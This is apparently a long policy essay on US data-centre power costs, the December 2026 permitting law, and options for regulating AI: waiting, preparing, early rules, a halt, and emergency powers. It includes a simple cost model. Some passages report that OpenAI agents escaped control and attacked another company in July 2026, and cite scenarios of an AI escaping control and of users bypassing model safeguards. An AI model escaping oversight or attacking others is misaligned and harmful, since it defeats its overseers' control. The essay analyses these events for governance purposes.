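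The operators also want to limit how much other customers pay for data centres' grid upgrades. The Southwest Power Pool would spread the cost of an upgrade across its region only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. If a 200-megawatt data centre needed a $60 million upgrade, other customers would share $25 million and the data centre would pay $35 million. The data centre would also have to provide financial security in case it left early. These rules would protect households from paying for abandoned projects, but large cloud companies can raise the money more easily than small developers.

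PJM, which expects power shortages from 2027, had already tried to protect other customers from blackouts with a plan that would have made large new users arrange extra supply or be the first to lose power in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it found that the plan intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore cannot cut off new data centres before homes or hospitals unless states set rules for doing so, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC did let PJM start a register of large users, which should at least help it notice new demand sooner.

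### Do data centres raise household bills?

US electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as overall inflation in 2025, according to the Center for American Progress's *A Plan for American Electricity Affordability*. Utilities' spending on ageing power lines and storm protection contributed more to higher prices between 2019 and 2025 than data centres did, according to research that Lawson and colleagues summarise. Prices generally fell in the states where data centres grew fastest, possibly because utilities could spread fixed costs over more sales.

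That effect may not last once spare capacity runs out. If a grid has too few power stations, new data centres bid up the price for everyone. This seems to have contributed to higher prices in PJM's region in 2025 and 2026. One modelling study found that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise average US electricity costs by 6% to 29%, and by up to 57% in some regions. Although data centres had little effect on past bills, residents are right to worry about future increases.

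### Restrictions in Texas and at the ballot box

Most of Texas has its own grid, outside FERC's authority over rates. Under a law from June 2025, large new users there must pay for connection studies and be able to cut their demand in an emergency. Forecasters lowered their estimate of the state's peak demand for summer 2026 by 3.7 gigawatts from the previous year's, because operators could curtail more data centres. Texas paused approvals in August 2026. A pause makes developers who have already paid for land and equipment wait longer, but it gives officials time to check that they are not promising the same spare power to several projects.

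In the November 2026 elections, voters across the country passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Nearby residents often object to noise, water use, generator fumes and higher bills. A local ban spares them these problems, but the community gives up tax revenue and construction jobs. The developer has to find another site and may have to restart its permits and grid studies. If it moves to a poorer county that is less able to object, people there face the same problems instead.

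### The permitting law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is the largest change to US project permits in decades. Its sponsors introduced it in September 2026, after years of negotiations. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next*, 2026), the House passed it on 1 December, and President Trump signed it on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*, 2026). Supporters feared losing their chance when the new Congress met, but many Democrats wanted to wait and use their new majorities to negotiate a better deal (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*).

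The bill described in Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* gives federal agencies 120 days, in most cases, to approve or reject a project after finishing its environmental review. It gives opponents 150 days to bring certain lawsuits and lets agencies revoke an existing permit only in limited circumstances. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve some power lines between states when state permits stall.

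Builders argue that slow permits hold up projects that already have funding. *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster*, from Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, counted more than 650 major projects in the federal permitting queue. Environmental groups are divided over the permitting law. Some expect it to help wind and solar farms, while the Natural Resources Defense Council supports its provisions on power lines but opposes its changes to environmental law, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Tribes and conservation groups also object that communities will have less say over projects near them.

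The law also directs FERC to make data centres pay their share of the grid's costs and the extra costs they cause. One analysis estimated that they would contribute about $55 billion over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules, according to Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). Another predicted that households would save $50 to $78 a year by 2040. Both estimates come from a statement by Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, and depend on pricing rules that FERC has not yet written.

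The law should help most with power lines that cross several states, because federal permits are often a major obstacle there. It will do less for a gas plant beside a data centre on private land, which mainly needs state and local permits. Its developer would still have to wait for a turbine.

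## Whether to regulate early, wait or prepare

Legislators who want an AI law in two years have to begin before anyone knows what models will be able to do by then. If they wait for clear evidence of harm, the harm may continue for two years before a rule takes effect. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to wait, pass binding rules before harm occurs, build up the government's ability to respond, or halt development until the law catches up.

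### The case for waiting

In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. An oil company with a drilling lease, for example, can see whether prices rise before it pays for a well. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a similar option. Once they adopt a rule, they lose the chance to write a better-informed one, so the rule's benefits have to cover that loss as well as its direct costs. He adds that, in the meantime, agencies can already apply laws on consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination to AI.

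Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a bad early rule can also be hard to remove, because companies reorganise their business around it and people whose work depends on it defend it. Such a rule can also spread beyond the state that adopted it. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers used potentially toxic flame retardants before people understood the health risks. Dickinson and Frazier would leave most disputes over AI to the courts, which can apply old principles to new facts. If a chatbot defames someone, a judge can ask whether the company kept publishing a statement it knew was false. Lawsuits also reveal failures that legislators could not have predicted.

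But keeping the option to regulate later is worthwhile only if a government can use it in time. If a government needs 24 months to respond, harm continues for 24 months after it decides to act. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and a company may be unable to pay for the damage from a very large disaster. Rinehart says that for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, detection matters more than prevention. If he is right, governments still need to start building ways to detect danger.

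### Rules before harm

Governments can do little about some harms after they occur. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company publishes a model's weights because its safeguards passed every test. Within months, users find a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model makes it much easier to develop biological weapons. No government can recall the weights from everyone who has downloaded them, or from a foreign state that has stolen them. Only a rule that applied before the release or theft could have helped.

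Protections also take time to develop. For this reason, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks. It also warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. Early safeguards may therefore protect the industry as well as the public.

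Winter and Bullock (2026) reply in *Radical Optionality* that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Excessive caution can also kill people. They argue that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution from other fuels. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, which counts against some scholars' claim that any chance of extinction outweighs every finite benefit.

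This reply is more convincing against broad rules than against narrow ones. A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them next year, but it cannot take them back once they are published. By Rinehart's own reasoning about options, a rule that delays an irreversible step can keep more choices open than no rule would.

### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", which means regulating lightly now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. They start from the possibility that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years. Nobody knows what AI that powerful would do, but some government oversight would be inevitable, and building capable institutions takes years. They would therefore spend almost unlimited public money on preparation. They think a measure would be justified if it had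 a 5% chance of improving the outcome and otherwise achieved nothing.

Most of their measures would require little of companies. They estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. People who favour stricter rules can support these measures as a first step. If AI progress stalls, the main loss would be taxpayers' money.

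The main weakness of this approach is that a government can keep preparing forever if nobody decides in advance when it must act. Winter and Bullock's list also has many ways to learn about a danger but few ways to stop it. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. With better reporting in July 2026, officials could have learned sooner, once OpenAI knew, that its agents had escaped, but the reporting would not have given them a clear power to order a shutdown. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators adopt if-then commitments as rules. A legislature would still have to agree on the condition and the consequence beforehand, which is a form of early regulation.

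### Halting development

A halt would slow the technology rather than make the government respond faster. In early December 2026, the advocacy group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, to stop all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though not all of them would necessarily support a complete halt.

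During a halt in development, capabilities would barely grow, however slowly the legislature moved. But a halt that bound every American company would need a law. That law would have to pass the same committees and Senate vote, and survive the same possible veto, as the rules the halt was meant to allow time for. Other countries would also have to agree, and inspectors would need a way to check that they complied. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of this in the near future.

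An indefinite halt might also reduce the pressure on legislators to finish legislation. The EU passed its Digital Omnibus in under eight months partly because legal duties would otherwise have begun on a fixed date. A halt with an end date would preserve some of that pressure.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. IFP, a think tank, proposes a limited version in which officials and companies would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would move some of its staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP does not think the evidence yet justifies such a shift, but it wants the government to have guidelines ready. This would be less disruptive than a full halt, though someone would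 have to measure the automation and enforce the thresholds.

### A simple cost model

A model with invented numbers illustrates when waiting, preparing or acting now leads to the smallest loss. Suppose society loses 10 units from adopting a rule, no matter when the government adopts it. If the feared harm is real, society also loses 2 units a month until the government responds. An unprepared government takes 24 months to respond. Preparing cuts this to 3 months but adds 1 unit to society's loss. Let p be the probability that the harm is real.

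- Waiting costs nothing if the harm is not real. If it is, society pays 48 for the harm and 10 for the rule, so the expected cost is 58p.
- Preparing always costs 1. If the harm is real, society also pays 6 for the harm and 10 for the rule, so the expected cost is 1 + 16p.
- Acting now costs 10 whether or not the harm is real, and prevents all of it.

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1/42, or about 2.4%, because 58p is then less than 1 + 16p. Acting now has the lowest when p is above 9/16, or about 56%, because 1 + 16p is then more than 10. Preparing has the lowest in between. At a 10% probability, for example, the expected loss is 5.8 for waiting, 2.6 for preparing and 10 for acting now.

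If preparation were impossible, the government should regulate once the risk, p, passed 10/58, or about 17%. Someone who put the risk at 5% and someone who put it at 40% would then disagree about whether to regulate, but both should choose preparation when it is available.

The table shows how the thresholds move when one assumption changes.

| Change | Waiting is cheapest | Preparing is cheapest | Acting now is cheapest |
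|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 56% | Above 56% |
| Preparation cuts the lag only to 12 months | Below 4.2% | 4.2% to 26% | Above 26% |
| Monthly harm doubles every four months | Below 0.15% | 0.15% to 52% | Above 52% |
| Irreversible loss of 100 in month 6 | Below 0.7% | 0.7% to 56% | Above 56% |
| Irreversible loss of 100 in month 1 | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 7.8% | Above 7.8% |
| Irreversible loss of 1,000 in month 1 | Below 0.9% | Never | Above 0.9% |
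| An early rule has a 50% chance of missing the harm | Below 2.4% | Above 2.4% | Never |
| Preparation brings a 10% chance of abuse costing 50 | Below 14% | 14% to 25% | Above 25% |

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting now only if it would occur before a prepared government could respond. A government that can respond in three months would prevent a loss that comes in month 6, but it would be too late for one that comes in month 1. If that earlier loss would be large enough, the government should act now even if its probability is only 1%. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model is closer to the month 1 case.

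The risk that an early rule misses the harm weakens the case for acting now. If it does miss, society suffers 24 months of harm and then has to pay for a second rule. Once the chance of a miss exceeds about 12%, preparing costs less than acting now, even if the harm is certain. This assumes that the later rule works, but a government that writes a rule in three months under pressure may also get it wrong.

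In the last row, the risk of abuse of power makes preparation much less attractive, because society bears that risk even if the feared harm never appears. The risk depends on what the government prepares. A standing power to shut down AI models gives officials an obvious new way to punish a company, while hiring scientists gives them few. An early licensing law could also be abused, but the model does not include that risk.

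### Reports, staff and rehearsals

To respond faster, a government has to notice a danger, get the information to someone with authority, and know what to do. Wasil and colleagues looked for gaps in the US government's ability to do this by imagining three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model, and the biological weapons case. In 2024 developers had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not a dangerous ability that staff noticed in some other way. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why a model that speeds up AI research could threaten national security. The government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

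They recommend regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers, a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside companies, as at American nuclear plants. The July 2026 attack suggests that inspectors would be more useful than interviews. OpenAI did not realise for nine days that its agents were responsible, so its researchers could not have told an interviewer during that time. An inspector with access to the company's monitoring records would have had a better chance of noticing, if the company had monitored the test.

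Incident reporting has gaps as well. IFP concludes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a separate bill of June 2026, would also cover cases where an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research. Employees may know of dangers that their managers do not report. SB 53 protects only some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those responsible for managing those risks. A bipartisan federal bill would protect employees who report serious dangers even if the company has broken no law.

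Reports are of little use without people who can understand them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, had an annual budget of about $10 million when Egan and colleagues wrote. They proposed $59.2 million, including $34.2 million for 100 staff and $5 million for computing. IFP wants at least $84 million a year. Even with more money, CAISI would struggle to compete for talent, because Egan and colleagues budgeted for salaries of $190,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. This would be cheaper than keeping them all on staff, but some of the experts might have to judge their own employers.

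For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in 2024. The experts agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will probably depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had invited 203 people and very few from industry replied. But the finding fits the experience of the EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers before it had the extra staff it wanted.

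Egan and colleagues also recommend that officials write a playbook for each type of emergency, setting out which legal powers apply and who must be told. Officials should test the playbooks in regular exercises. CISA, the federal cyber security agency, ran two AI exercises with companies in 2024 and used the results in a guide it published in January 2025. But plans can go out of date. The national plan for responding to cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial revision.

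The United States has also been slow to learn from incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks, completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time and could not force companies to hand over evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose an AI version with full-time members and subpoena power. Neither they nor Wasil and colleagues measure how much time any of these proposals would save.

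### Rules that can change

Legislators can make later responses faster by letting an agency update a law's definitions. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator decide what counts as a frontier model, since a legislature would have to pass a new law to change a figure such as SB 1047's cost threshold. But the power to update numbers does not help if the law's basic category fits badly. The EU's AI Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk but not the decision to regulate models. Agencies are also less accountable to voters, so a legislature has to decide how much power to delegate.

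Dickinson and Frazier suggest a sunrise clause, under which a law takes effect only when the government can enforce it. For example, a duty to publish safety tests might begin once a regulator had enough staff to check them. Such a clause could have spared the EU from rushing to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems when the technical standards were late. But a government that dislikes a law could keep it from taking effect by never hiring the staff. Setting a latest start date would limit that risk.

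### Regulators that use AI

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that governments will need to use AI themselves to keep up. Export control agencies could use it to look for suspicious sales, testing bodies to check new models more quickly, and legislators' staff to find conflicts between a bill and existing laws. American civilian agencies have been slow to adopt such tools. The Department of Defense accounts for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, although it has historically made up a minority of federal spending on information technology. Other agencies have old computer systems and undigitised records, and their staff gain little from taking a risk on something new.

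AI would speed up some parts of rulemaking much more than others. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, of which officials spend six on research, drafting and reading comments. If AI makes that work three times faster, the rule still takes 20 months, because the comment period and the negotiations between departments take as long as before. AI also cannot pass a bill that lacks the votes in Congress. The gains should be larger for inspections and incident response, where analysis takes up more of the time.

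Agencies that delay adopting AI may have to rush it in a crisis, with less time for testing and security. Vaintrob proposes gradual adoption now and emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. But an agency that depends on a developer's model may find it harder to supervise that developer. The model could also contain faults or biases that its users cannot detect. Agencies could reduce these risks by using several suppliers and keeping enough human experts to check the results.

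### The dangers of emergency powers

The US government already has many emergency powers. Egan and colleagues note that a declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 can activate more than 130 laws. The law presidents use most often after such a declaration covers international transactions and requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect dangerous software within days, but it has no such power over private companies in general. Neither power suits a case where one American company's agents attack another American company.

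A broader power would bring more false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, or about 50 models. Officials who shut down every flagged model would be right only about 15% of the time. They would do better to respond first with a step they could easily undo, such as a short delay for a second test.

Officials can also use emergency powers for other purposes. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that the Pentagon appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They acknowledge that the government might need to do some of the same things in a real emergency, such as making a company change a dangerous model. The power would be the same in both cases, so safeguards have to depend on who reviews its use and how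 soon.

### Expiry dates and courts

Emergency powers often last longer than the emergency. An expiry date is meant to prevent this, but it works poorly if the person who holds the power can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have extended it every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

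Expiry dates have had mixed results even when Congress controls renewal. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, had 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 permanent. Officials used one of the remaining two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In May 2015, nearly two years after a leak revealed the programme, an appeals court ruled it unlawful. The provision expired on 1 June, and Congress banned the bulk collection the next day. The deadline forced a vote, but the leak and the court ruling gave legislators a reason to demand changes.

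Expiry dates can also remove useful protections by accident. One law shielded companies when they shared information about cyber threats with the government. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had still not renewed it a month later, according to Egan and colleagues. Dickinson and Frazier want AI laws to expire unless evidence shows that the laws work, but they don't test how often expiry dates improve laws in practice.

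Courts can stop an abuse, but seldom immediately. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, a trial judge ruled against him after 21 days and the Supreme Court after 55. The government's restriction on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so a challenge decided at that pace would have come too late to help Anthropic. Judges may also defer to the government in a crisis. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, almost three years after President Franklin Roosevelt authorised it.

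A power to shut down AI models would therefore need faster checks than these. The law could end an order after two weeks unless a court extended it, and require officials to show the court their evidence within days, in private if necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company obey while it appealed, and sets no expiry date for the power itself. A two-week limit might end a justified order too soon if the court was slow, but officials could issue a new order if they had new evidence.
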